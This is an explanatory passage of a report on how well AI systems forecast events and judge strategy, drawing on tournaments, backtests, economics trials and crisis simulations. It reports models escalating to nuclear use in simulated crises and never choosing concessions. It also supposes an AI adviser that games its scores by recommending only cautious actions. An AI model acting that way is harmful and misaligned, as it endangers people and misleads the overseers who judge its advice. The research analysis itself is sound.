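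Good forecasts don't guarantee profits either. Stair AI (2026), a company that sells tools for auditing AI agents, ran 56 agents as gamblers during the 2026 football World Cup. It found that 68% would have ended with more money if they had sized their bets to match their own stated probabilities. In 24% of the bets, the agent bet against the outcome its own reasoning most supported. These are also a company's figures, but they show why a trading record is a much worse measure of forecasting skill than a long list of scored forecasts.

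There is some public evidence that AI is good at forecasting financial questions. Preseen's bot beat all the human entrants in a Metaculus tournament on finance. Alexander guesses that bots are very slightly better than the best human forecasters at finance and very slightly worse at everything else.

### A predicted limit on forecasting skill

If AI has only just caught up, it may soon move well ahead, as it did in chess. But in a passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially when those humans work in teams with simple automated tools. They think that much of the error in such forecasts comes from chance, which no forecaster can remove, and that people are already close to the limit of possible accuracy.

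There is clearly a limit to how far ahead anyone can forecast. Weather forecasts, for example, become random about 15 days ahead because the atmosphere is chaotic. It is much less clear that the best human forecasters are already near the limit in geopolitics. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters could tell which events would happen 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. Someone who had studied only the ordinary forecasters might have put the limit far too low. Some errors also happen because nobody had time to read the relevant information, such as Ethiopian election results, and a faster reader can avoid those.

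The results so far fit the prediction, which allows for AI matching human forecasters. The Cup doesn't refute it, because it covers many subjects and ranks individuals, while the prediction is mainly about teams. ForecastBench can't refute it either, because its human forecasts date from 2024 and came from people who mostly worked alone. Metaculus's contests with professionals come closest to a fair test, but they also cover many subjects, from gasoline prices to sport.

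To refute the prediction, a bot team would have to beat a team of trained people clearly and repeatedly on the same geopolitical questions. The organisers would need to say in advance how large a lead counts as meaningful. If they chose five points on Metaculus's scale, and scores varied as much as they did in spring, about a hundred questions would give them a good chance of detecting it. The professionals already answer about that many in a season, so Metaculus could run the test by making all of those questions geopolitical.

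The organisers would also have to decide which tools the human team could use. Many human forecasters already use AI for research, and Hindustan Times quotes one at the British startup Mantic who treats his company's system as if it were another professional. If the human team could read the bots' forecasts first, it could copy them whenever it had nothing to add, and the bots would rarely get far ahead however good they became. The prediction is therefore worth testing only if "simple automated tools" excludes AI forecasters.

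If AI forecasters failed to pull ahead, the result would be harder to interpret. They might have reached the limit of what anyone can predict, or progress in the underlying models might have slowed. Alexander, who disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about most things, says he has found no decisive refutation of their prediction. He expects the trend to show within two years whether it is right.

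## Whether that accuracy extends to societal outcomes

AI forecasters have matched the best human forecasters mainly on questions that close within months, concern one event and have an answer nobody will dispute. Governments often need to know what difference a policy would make. For example, a minister considering a ban on phones in schools wants to know how exam results in five years would compare with and without the ban. Only one of those futures will happen, so nobody will observe the difference.

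The public contests provide little evidence of how accurately AI forecasts societal outcomes. Good Judgment complains in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that the questions resolved by then were mostly short-range and rich in data, which favours AI. *The near-term potential of AI forecasting* adds that valuable questions tend to be hard and need something closer to a research project than the few hours most public forecasts receive.

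### Conditional forecasts

A conditional forecast gives the probability of an outcome if some other event happens, such as a stock market crash if the Democrats win the next election. FutureSearch, Preseen and Mantic all offer such forecasts. According to Astral Codex Ten, which spoke to researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute in 2026, the institute had tested AI on conditional questions about a year earlier and found it significantly worse at them than at ordinary ones. The systems didn't seem to fully understand what a condition was. The institute does not appear to have published the test, so outsiders can't check the size of the gap.

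The chance of B if A happens can be confused with the chance that both happen. If A has a 10% chance, and B has a 60% chance once A has happened, the chance of both is 6%. A system that answers 6% when asked for the conditional forecast is badly wrong, though its arithmetic is correct. In Paleka and colleagues' consistency tests, OpenAI's o1-mini often gave forecasts that broke this multiplication rule.

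The institute's researchers expect AI to improve at this gradually. They thought it was still worse than the top superforecasters, but they would not guess whether it was better or worse than an average smart person. They are preparing a benchmark that should measure how well AI now handles conditional questions, with results due within a few months.

Conditional forecasts are slow to test because researchers can score them only if the condition comes true. If 200 questions each have a condition with a 10% chance of coming true, only about 20 will produce a score. It is therefore hardest to build a track record on bold policies that governments rarely adopt. Prediction markets have the same difficulty, since they must refund all bets when the condition isn't met, and few have tried conditional questions.

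### Causal forecasts

Even a perfect conditional forecast can mislead a voter who wants to know what a party would do to the economy. Suppose the economy is equally likely to be weak or strong on election day. Voters blame the government for a weak economy, so Party X, the opposition party, has an 80% chance of winning if the economy is weak and a 20% chance if it is strong. Whoever wins, a weak economy has a 70% chance of being bad a year later and a strong one has a 20% chance. These assumptions give the following probabilities, which add up to 100%.

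| Economy on election day | Winner | Bad economy a year later | Good economy a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Party X | 28% | 12% |
| Weak | Another party | 7% | 3% |
| Strong | Party X | 2% | 8% |
| Strong | Another party | 8% | 32% |

Party X wins in 50 of 100 cases, and a bad economy follows in 30 of those 50, so the correct conditional forecast is 60%. If another party wins, a bad economy follows in 15 of 50 cases, or 30%. A forecaster who says "if Party X wins, the economy will probably be worse" is correct, but Party X's win doesn't cause the bad economy. Party X wins more often when the economy is already weak. When the economy starts weak, the chance of a bad year is 70% under either winner (28 of 40 cases for Party X and 7 of 10 for another party), and when it starts strong, the chance is 20% under either.

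A causal forecast compares the two winners while holding the starting economy fixed, and here the difference is zero. The institute's researchers suggested to Astral Codex Ten that AI could make causal forecasts by holding many background conditions fixed at once. Ten yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the country is at war, produce 1,024 combinations. That is too many to ask a person to estimate, but an AI forecaster could estimate them all at extra expense. At least one company already tries something like this, though no study has measured how well it works.

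The method depends heavily on the choice of conditions. A forecaster who left the starting economy out of the table would find that Party X raises the chance of a bad year by 30 points. Adding the wrong condition also causes errors. If Party X did harm the economy by frightening investors, and the forecaster held fixed investors' confidence after the election, the estimate would leave out most of the harm. The combinations would also have an average probability of about 0.1%, and nobody has shown that AI can estimate such small probabilities well.

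### Replayed games

Testing a causal forecast requires knowing what would have happened otherwise. The institute plans to use Freeciv, a free strategy game modelled on the Civilization series, in which rival civilizations found cities, develop technologies and fight wars. Researchers can save a game, change one thing, and continue playing from the same point.

*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) describes an early version. The researchers stop a game between computer players at turn 60 and give the forecaster a report of about 300 lines, with maps, on each civilization's cities, treasury and technologies. The forecaster answers questions about later turns, up to turn 270. For causal questions, the researchers change the saved game by giving one civilization 500 extra gold or switching its government to a republic, then resume play. They tell the forecaster about the change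 and score its answers against the altered game.

All nine models in the pilot forecast the altered games better when they knew about the change, with an average improvement of 0.013 to 0.062 depending on the model and the change. But the forecasts were not necessarily good. In a check on one model, Claude Opus 4.5, the Brier score was 0.169 for ordinary forecasts and 0.360 for forecasts about the switch to a republic, which is worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always answering 50%. Both results can be true if the model would have done even worse without knowing about the switch.

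Researchers can't measure the size of an effect from a single replay, because luck also changes how the game goes. If the extra gold raised a civilization's chance of surviving from 40% to 50%, they would need to play nearly 400 games with the gold and as many without it to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Lee and colleagues call their causal results a demonstration and suggest replaying each game many times in future work. They also have no useful human standard yet, because the combined forecasts of ten people in a small trial scored about the same as spreading the probability evenly over the possible answers.

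Astral Codex Ten argues for the plan by saying that AI may lose about as much accuracy in Freeciv as in the real world when it moves from ordinary to causal questions, even though the real world is harder. This may be too optimistic, because a model can work out from Freeciv's fixed rules what 500 gold will buy, while economists still disagree about what a tax cut does. Freeciv's computer players also follow set rules, whereas voters and companies change their behaviour when they expect a new policy.

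### Forecasts of experiments

Randomised experiments can test causal forecasts in the real world. Researchers assign people by chance to receive a treatment or not, so a difference between the groups too large to be luck must come from the treatment. If a model forecasts that difference before anyone publishes it, researchers can score the forecast against the result.

Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, used GPT-4 to predict the effects found in 70 survey experiments in the United States with 119,330 participants. They had the model answer as a representative range of Americans would after reading each version of the survey, then estimated the effects by comparing the simulated answers. The predictions were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of people. They correlated strongly with the real effects,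 including those from studies not yet public when the model's training data ended. An earlier version of the work, by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported a correlation of 0.85.

However, the model systematically overestimated the size of the effects. Correlation doesn't reveal this kind of error. If three messages raise support for a policy by 1, 2 and 3 points, and the model predicts 3, 6 and 9, the correlation is perfect. Those predictions are good enough for choosing the best message, but they would mislead a government that wanted to know whether any of the messages was worth its cost. The correlation between predicted and actual effects was also lower in a second set of 15 very large studies, though pooled expert forecasts did no better there.

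The newest test, Vivalt's *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026), examines how well models forecast the size of effects. Vivalt gave models the plans that economists had registered before running their studies, then compared the models' forecasts with results released after the models' training data ended. She measured effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people differ from one another. If pupils' exam marks have a standard deviation of 15 points, an effect of 0.2 standard deviations is 3 points.

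GPT-6 Astra forecast 862 effects from 21 papers. Half of its forecasts were within 0.053 standard deviations of the reported effect, which would be less than a point on that exam. Its mean squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.040 for always predicting no effect and 0.035 for predicting the average effect in the other papers. It exaggerated differences between effects only slightly, since when two of its forecasts differed by 0.10, the results differed by about 0.086 on average. The six models also gave ranges meant to contain the result 80% of the time, and for five of them the ranges did so 75% to 83% of the time.

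This is the best evidence so far that AI can make useful causal forecasts, but it covers a narrow set of questions. The 862 effects come from only 21 papers, so the sample is smaller than it looks. Vivalt began with 14,103 questions from 39 papers and could use 1,459 of them, partly because many had no matching result in the papers. She chose studies with detailed plans, which may be easier to forecast. She also didn't compare the AI with human forecasters, so the test doesn't show whether an economist who read the same plans would have done better.

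Even a perfect forecast of a trial can also be a poor forecast of a national policy, because a policy's scale can change its effects. If a thousand people take a welding course, welders' wages stay the same, and the trial shows what the course did for the people who took it. But if a government trains a million people, welders' wages may fall.

Other work gives reasons for caution. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) cites research in which language models predicted the results of economic field experiments but had blind spots on gender, ethnicity and social norms. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* calls simulated respondents unreliable and mainly studies ways to use models' predictions without replacing human participants.

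### Long-range forecasts

Short-range forecasting skill might not carry over to distant questions, for reasons unrelated to intelligence. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* (2023) points out that forecasters can't learn from feedback that takes decades to arrive. They may also learn the wrong lessons from short questions, such as that things will change more slowly than they think, which is good advice for the next three months but may be bad advice for the next thirty years.

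Direct evidence is scarce because few people made precise forecasts decades ago. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, looked for old forecasts to score and found many of them too vague. For example, a 1975 forecast that a satellite system would relay data "at gigabit rates" by 2000 did not specify how many gigabits or over what period. The foundation commissioned a follow-up study of long-range forecasts, but that study was also difficult to learn from.

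The main exception is *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023), in which Philip Tetlock and his co-authors scored forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 for periods of up to 25 years. Specialists beat non-specialists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change. A likely reason is that a weapons programme takes many years and leaves traces, whereas the Soviet Union broke up within months. How far ahead people can forecast therefore seems to depend heavily on the subject. The study covered outcomes that change slowly, and it tested only people.

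The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament on extinction risks also included nearer-term questions, 38 of which had resolved by mid-2025. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) finds that superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate on those 38. The two groups' estimates of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 had differed roughly eightfold. Their similar accuracy over three years gives no reason to believe one group over the other about the rest of the century.

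Researchers have measured how the accuracy of AI forecasts declines over a few years. *Long-Horizon Forecasting of Complete Financial Statements with Forma* (2026) compares general language models with Forma, a model built to forecast company accounts. One quarter ahead, the best language model, Claude Opus 4.8, explained 32.5% of the variation between outcomes and Forma explained 38.0%. Five years ahead, the figures were 7.8% and 23.7%. The accounts were still partly predictable at that distance, but the language model had lost most of its ability to predict them. In the Freeciv games, the average Brier score of nine models worsened from 0.205 at 30 turns ahead to 0.264 at 210 turns, slightly worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always saying 50%.

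Better models may not solve this. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) gave about thirty models the start of a rapidly growing series of numbers and asked for a range of possible later values. On measles cases in American states between 1928 and 1962, more capable models were more accurate two weeks ahead (a correlation of 0.64 between capability and accuracy) but less accurate 20 weeks ahead (−0.41). The same reversal appeared in the Freeciv games. More capable models also did worse at long range on Covid-19 cases, American house prices before the crash and hyperinflation.

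The more capable models were better at recognising exponential growth, so they raised the top of their forecast range to follow it and were less accurate when the growth stopped. They did better than the less capable models on a series that grew in a straight line before crashing. When Claude Opus 4.6 forecast Brazilian prices in the late 1980s, it noted that a currency reform could end the inflation but followed the trend anyway, and its middle estimate was about seven million times too high.

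In most of these tests the models received only numbers, without the news or history that an AI forecaster would look up. Naming the country and the start date removed the problem for Covid-19 but made no difference for hyperinflation, although the models could nearly always identify the crisis when asked. Merrill and colleagues also found that yes-or-no questions hide the failure. A forecaster who is certain that prices will exceed some level, and is wrong, gets a Brier score of 1 whether she expected double that level or a million times it. Most public contests rely heavily on such questions.

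### Backtests

Researchers try to avoid waiting for outcomes by backtesting, which means asking a model about past events as if it did not yet know what happened. Several papers have used backtesting to claim that AI beats the best human forecasters, but *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of eleven analyses, casts doubt on those claims. One claim is based on 177 old Metaculus questions, on which a language model scored 0.0934 and the human crowd scored 0.0952 (lower is better). Before a statistical adjustment, the model had scored 0.0999, worse than the crowd.

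The obvious danger is that the model read about the outcome in training. Researchers often tell it to ignore everything after a certain date, but it may not be able to. Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) devised a way to check this in *Fake Date Tests*, a Bank of Russia working paper. In one prompt, they told a model that it was May 2005, gave it the current American interest rate, growth and inflation, and asked for the interest rate a year later, with the instruction to use no other knowledge of anything after May 2002. A second prompt kept the figures and the instruction but moved the supposed date far into the future, beyond the model's release.

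A model that followed the instruction should give much the same forecasts both times, since it has the same information. If its forecasts for 2006 differ from those for the invented future, it is probably using training data about 2006. None of the models passed, including Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1, which anyone can download. The year itself might also affect a model's forecasts, for instance by leading it to predict lower interest rates in the distant future. A failed test therefore does not prove that the model reproduced an answer from its training data, but it does make the model's accuracy on past data hard to trust.

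Eliseev and Seleznev describe another problem that would remain even if the outcome could be removed from a model's memory. A model has detailed information about the years its training data covers, such as what central bankers were saying and how companies were reacting, but much less about the months after its release. A backtest therefore shows how well a model forecasts from a well-documented moment, and the present is never as well documented. Searching the web helps, but probably doesn't supply all the missing information.

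In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), Paleka, Goel and co-authors warn that in backtests, a search engine restricted to old pages can still reveal later events. The choice of questions can also reveal the answers. Suppose a researcher in 2026 collects questions that have already resolved, including one on whether a president will leave office before 2030. The answer must be "yes", because the question could not have resolved to "no" before 2030. A model that always predicted dramatic change would score well on such questions.

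The cleanest solution is to train a model only on text written before a certain date. Astral Codex Ten calls such a test the "dream" setup for long-range forecasting. Some researchers have built such models, but the cost has kept them several orders of magnitude smaller than modern ones. They could show whether a small model can forecast 25 years ahead, but the results may reveal little about a large one.

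### Forecasts of AI progress

People in AI safety are unusually willing to act on forecasts, and many most want forecasts about AI itself. Astral Codex Ten reports that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI's progress every year. In the summer of 2026, for example, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous unsolved problems in mathematics, by the end of the year.

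The record is less one-sided when the questions are chosen in advance. Epoch AI, a research organisation, analysed a survey in which 421 people predicted the state of AI at the end of 2025. The table compares their median forecasts with what happened.

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
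| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasts for test scores were mostly close, and one was too high. The forecasts for effects on society were much worse. Revenue was almost double its median forecast, and public concern was less than a third of its median forecast. Effects on society are harder to predict partly because there is less data to extrapolate from. The respondents were also far from typical. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, yet even they underestimated revenue.

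Forecasters disagree about what the underestimates mean. Some think they may need no explanation, since even well-calibrated forecasters are sometimes surprised. If well-calibrated forecasters gave twenty independent events a 5% chance each, five or more would happen only about one time in 400. But forecasts about AI are not independent. If progress between 2022 and 2026 was faster than expected, forecasts about mathematics, coding and revenue would all have been too low for the same reason. Twenty misses would then be little more evidence than one, and forecasters should not expect to be too low next time.

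Others think the usual forecasting method fails for AI. Good forecasters normally start from how often similar things have happened and adjust slightly for the case at hand. In politics, they have learned to distrust general ideas. This approach works badly if the best guide to AI is a general idea, such as the finding that models improve predictably with more computing power. The survey offers some support for this view. On Cybench, where the median forecast was 20 points too low, many of those who explained their forecasts said the test looked hard instead of extrapolating from scores on other tests.

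More years of results would help settle the dispute. Future errors should keep falling on the low side if the method is flawed, and on both sides if the past misses were a single piece of bad luck. But if all the forecasts in a given year share the same error, each year adds only about one observation, however many questions people ask.

Trusting trends more does not always improve forecasts either. Merrill and colleagues found that capable models erred by expecting exponential growth to continue, while forecasters of AI erred by expecting it to slow down. The difficulty in both cases is knowing when a trend will break.

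Users who suspect an AI forecaster of being too sceptical about AI can't easily correct it. The institute's researchers said that telling it to assume the views of people who expect rapid progress doesn't work, because it raises all its AI-related estimates without working out the consequences. Users could instead ask which policies would reduce the risk if superintelligence arrived by 2030, but AI was recently weak at answering conditional questions like this.

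### How predictable societies and lives are

AI forecasts can only be as accurate as the available evidence allows, which may not be very accurate on some social questions. *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Igor Grossmann and co-authors, 2023) describes tournaments in which teams of social scientists forecast monthly changes in political polarisation, life satisfaction, racial bias and similar measures in the United States. On average the teams did no better than members of the public or simple rules, such as assuming that the historical average would continue. Teams that used simpler models and past data tended to do better. An AI forecaster could therefore beat most experts on such questions and still be little more accurate than a simple rule.

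Individual lives are also hard to predict. In the Fragile Families Challenge, 160 research teams received data on several thousand American families, with thousands of facts about each child from birth to age nine, and had to predict six outcomes at age fifteen, including school grades and whether the family had been evicted. Matthew Salganik, Ian Lundberg and co-authors reported in 2020 that the best models explained about 20% of the variation in grades and material hardship and about 5% in the other outcomes. These models were only slightly better than a simple one with four variables. The teams used the machine learning methods of the time, but later models would have had the same data, which did not include a parent's sudden illness or an inspiring teacher.

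These results are compatible with Vivalt's. A trial measures an average, and much of the luck that makes one pupil's marks unpredictable cancels out over a thousand pupils. National events don't average out this way, because a country has one government at a time and one disease outbreak can change everyone's plans. So AI may well predict the average effect of a tutoring programme on marks much better than it predicts one pupil's marks or a country's political mood in ten years.

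A ministry that could collect local data can also ask how much the model's general knowledge is worth. *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (2026) measures this by the number of observations an ordinary statistical program would need to match the language model. If that number is fifty, the ministry would probably do better to run a small survey, but if it is fifty thousand, the model could save it a great deal of money.

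Few studies directly compare AI forecasters with experts on questions about the condition of a society. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) compares forecasts from Mantic, FutureSearch and Preseen with those of the experts it surveys, and includes a version of the experts' forecasts corrected for their usual pessimism. The experts answered only six of the questions, so even when all six have resolved, the comparison will be too small to show who is more accurate.

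## How AI performs at strategic judgement

Even after estimating how likely an event is, someone still has to decide what to do about it. Suppose a baker is considering cutting her prices. She expects to earn $200 more a week if the bakery across the street keeps its prices, and $100 less if it cuts them too. She gains on average if the chance of her rival following is below two in three, so a good forecast of that chance would help her a lot. But it wouldn't give her other options, such as selling to offices, or settle whether she would accept lower profits to keep all her staff. Her rival might also react differently to a cut that looked temporary. Strategy therefore requires options, aims and a model of how others will respond, as well as forecasts.

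Some scholars of business strategy doubt that AI can produce innovative strategies. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) describes Felin and Zenger's argument that such strategies come from new theories of what causes what. In their view, a system trained on existing text can recombine ideas that people have already expressed, but it can't produce the theory that shows which facts matter. The experiments so far mostly test narrower skills than producing such a theory.

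### Ranking new ventures

Csaszar and his co-authors tested whether AI can judge options that other people propose. They used 30 American technology projects raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter in autumn 2025. All the projects launched after the models' training data ended, and the researchers posted the predictions online before anyone knew the results.

People and models received the same project summaries of about 500 words, which left out the product's name and the money raised so far. Each model compared every pair of projects, in both orders, and predicted which would raise more money. The researchers recruited 346 managers online, who each made three comparisons. Three investors, all students or recent graduates of a leading MBA programme, ranked the 30 projects on paper while being filmed, so they couldn't consult an AI.

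The main measure was rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ordering and about 0 for a random one. The last column of the table shows how much money the five projects a forecaster ranked highest raised, as a share of what the five most successful projects raised.

| Forecaster | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order | Share of the top five's money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.74 | 79% | over 83% |
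| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% | 50% |
| 346 managers combined | 0.19 | 56% | 85% |
| Weakest investor | 0.04 | 52% | below 50% |

The gap between Gemini and the managers is very unlikely to be luck (p = 0.001). The gap between Gemini and the best investor is less certain (p = 0.063), and nobody knew beforehand that Gemini would be the best of the 19 models. But several versions of GPT-5 also scored between 0.67 and 0.71. Csaszar and colleagues repeated the test on 26 other projects, this time without people. The correlations were somewhat lower, but Gemini and the GPT-5 models were again among the strongest.

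The models may have done well largely because they knew what Kickstarter's backers like to buy. In the paper's list of projects, the eight that raised the most were all physical products, such as a modular vacuum cleaner, and the six that raised less than $100 were all apps or other software. A rule that only ranked the 13 physical products above the 17 apps, websites and programs would have had a rank correlation of about 0.63, higher than any of the human results. This rule was drawn up with the results known, though someone who had followed crowdfunding for years might have guessed it. Knowing what backers like is useful to an investor, but it is very different from being able to invent a strategy.

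The managers' result shows that the best forecaster depends on the decision. Their combined ranking was close to random, but its top five projects included the big successes. Two projects raised 78% of the top five's money, so the last column mostly shows whether a forecaster picked those two. Someone who could back only five projects would have done better following the managers' ranking than the best investor's, even though the best investor ordered more pairs correctly.

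Averaging Gemini's ranking with the best investor's made it less accurate, lowering the correlation from 0.74 to 0.67. The researchers warn of an "augmentation trap", in which people who review a better forecaster's work make it worse. However, with 30 projects, a difference this small could easily be luck. A firm choosing a model in October 2025 also couldn't have known that Gemini would come first and that the Claude models would rank near the bottom of the AI systems. And the researchers only averaged finished rankings, so the investor couldn't question Gemini's reasons.

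A test on thirty Kickstarter projects can support the claim that some 2025 models screened crowdfunding pitches better than typical managers did, but it can't show that AI would choose better acquisitions for a company. The success of an acquisition depends on how the buyer runs the new business and how competitors react, whereas in this test Kickstarter's backers did not react to the forecasts and nobody had to carry out a plan.

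### Advice to Kenyan entrepreneurs

Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, tested advice that people had to carry out. They recruited 640 small business owners in Kenya and gave a random half an AI adviser on WhatsApp and the other half a standard business guide. The adviser ran on GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and was instructed to act as a Kenyan business mentor. The researchers then tracked the businesses' revenues and profits for five months.

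The researchers found no clear average effect. They could rule out benefits as large as those found in other studies of simpler tasks such as writing, but they could have missed a modest benefit. A simple comparison of 640 people split into two equal groups has a good chance of detecting an effect only if it is at least about 0.22 standard deviations, though adjusting for each owner's earlier profits would help detect smaller ones.

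The average combined opposite results for two groups of owners. Those whose businesses were already doing well gained just over 15% from the adviser, while those whose businesses were doing badly did about 8% worse. Otis and colleagues found that the two groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, but differed in which suggestions they chose and how they put them into practice. In *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East), the researchers conclude that the owner's judgement was the key factor.

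An adviser might tell a struggling shopkeeper to cut prices, advertise and stock more goods. Each suggestion suits some shops, but a price cut could ruin one that already sells at almost no profit. The owner has to judge which suggestions suit her shop, so the people who most need strategic advice may be the least able to use it, at least when it comes as a list of plausible ideas. A newer model might ask about her margins first, or rank its suggestions as the models in the Kickstarter study ranked projects. The experiment tested only one adviser, built on GPT-4, so it can't show whether that would help weaker businesses.

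### Simulated international crises

In an international crisis, each side has to predict an opponent who is trying to predict it. Researchers have studied how AI handles this by having models play national leaders. Rivera and colleagues (2024) did this with ready-made language models and scored how far they escalated over time. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) extended the method to legal and moral risks. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of Rivera's models escalated, often suddenly and with no reliable pattern, and that in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

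Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis without nuclear options. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) quotes their finding that the models' responses "can be more aggressive" and changed significantly with the scenario. Both studies used models that are now several generations old.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in total. Each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move and announced an intended action. They then chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital. Twelve of the games had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns.

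| Model | Games in which it reached the nuclear-use level | Wins over other models, no deadline | Wins over other models, deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

At least one side reached the nuclear-use level in 95% of the games. That level starts with a limited nuclear strike, but it also includes two more extreme steps that only threaten cities, which a player could take without having fired anything. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice because the simulation imitated accidents by sometimes making a nuclear move more extreme than the player had intended. Eight of the 30 available actions were concessions, and no model ever chose one. Opponents de-escalated only 25% of the time after a nuclear move.

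The games also show that a forecaster with a good record can still be wrong about a decisive move. Claude's forecasts of its opponents were the most accurate on average. But in one game, when Claude had a commanding lead with two turns left, it took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign that its opponent's resolve "may be cracking". GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. Claude had described GPT-5.2's past behaviour well, but the approaching deadline gave GPT-5.2 a reason to behave differently.

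The win rate measures good judgement only for a leader who shares the aims that the game rewards. GPT-5.2 lost all four games it played against other models without a deadline. Payne treats this as poor strategy, but a government might well prefer losing some territory to fighting a nuclear war. In one game, GPT-5.2 wrote that its aim was to recover territory while avoiding "a spiral into actual nuclear employment". When it played against itself in one scenario, the game lasted 40 turns and neither side went beyond hinting at nuclear weapons.

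### Whether the models were playing to the genre

Payne's rules rewarded escalation. In each turn, the side that escalated further generally gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game. The models were told in one prompt that backing down would drive away allies, and in another that the side that hesitated faced "total annihilation". Language models are also trained on a great deal of Cold War strategy, and probably on many thrillers in which leaders go to the brink of war. They may have escalated because that suited the game and the genre. If so, their moves are weak evidence of what they would advise a real president.

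Payne replies that the same prompts produced very different behaviour in the three models, and that each model kept its style whichever country it played. This shows that the prompts did not determine every move, but they may still have made all three models escalate more than they otherwise would have. Another paper on crisis games, *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), states explicitly that it does not aim to show that models behave as human leaders or states do.

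Models escalated less in a test with a different format. Jensen and colleagues gave eight models, including GPT-5.2, nuclear-policy scenarios as single multiple-choice questions, with no opponent and no territory to win, and collected about 380,000 answers. In scenarios about escalation, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model, and chose to use them in under 2%.

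The contrast with Payne's 95% arises partly because that figure counts games rather than answers. A player who had a 2% chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would do so at least once in about 28% of 16-turn games. GPT-5.2 reached the nuclear-use level in 64% of its games, so the counting method probably doesn't explain the whole difference. The rules and the presence of an opponent may explain much of the rest, but the two studies differ in too many ways to separate the causes.

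Jensen and colleagues also found signs that models draw on what they associate with a country. In otherwise identical scenarios, the models chose nuclear options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Some of this difference may be sound strategy, because countries have different nuclear doctrines, and the models sometimes cited China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first. But the models could also be reproducing how their training texts portray North Korea. The language of the prompt can also matter. The same paper cites research in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

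The answers were also unstable. When the researchers asked the same escalation question five times, with the options in random order, a model gave the same answer every time in only 43% of cases. In 24% of cases it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Advice that changes like this without new facts is hard to rely on. But consistency does not guarantee good judgement. Gemini was the most consistent model on these questions, and it also chose nuclear use most often.

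Neither study included human players, so neither shows whether these models are more aggressive than experts. Leaders have not used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but that record is a poor comparison because none of them faced Payne's scoring rules. Having experts play the same games with the same prompts would be a better test. If they escalated as often as the models, the rules would be the most likely cause, but if they made concessions that the models never made, the problem would lie more with the models.

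### Evidence when nobody sees the other path

A company that follows AI advice and prospers might have prospered more by ignoring it. As with causal forecasts, the best way to find out is to randomise, which an organisation that makes many similar decisions could do easily. Suppose a foundation's staff and an AI adviser disagree about which of two applicants deserves a grant. The foundation could draw lots to decide, and after a few hundred such cases compare the results of the projects the AI preferred with those of the projects the staff preferred.

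Researchers can also test strategic judgement in simulations they can replay, such as Freeciv. Csaszar and colleagues cite work by Allen and McDonald (2026) in which language models outperformed people in a business simulation. A player can win such a game just by learning its fixed rules, so researchers could change the rules or the opponents without warning to see who adapts.

People can at least test an AI adviser's predictions of how others will respond to a single large decision. Before a government acts, the adviser could give probabilities for what each ally and rival would do under each option. Only the forecasts for the chosen option can be scored, but over many decisions the scores would show whether the adviser understands the other parties. However, an adviser could improve its scores by recommending only cautious actions that provoke predictable responses.

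Whether AI can come up with good options is harder to test. A panel could compare plans from people and AI systems without knowing who wrote which, but it would be judging how promising the plans looked, and a fluent plan can look better than it is. The Kenyan owners had plenty of plausible suggestions, and some owners still ended up worse off.

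## Whether the estimates are honest and independent

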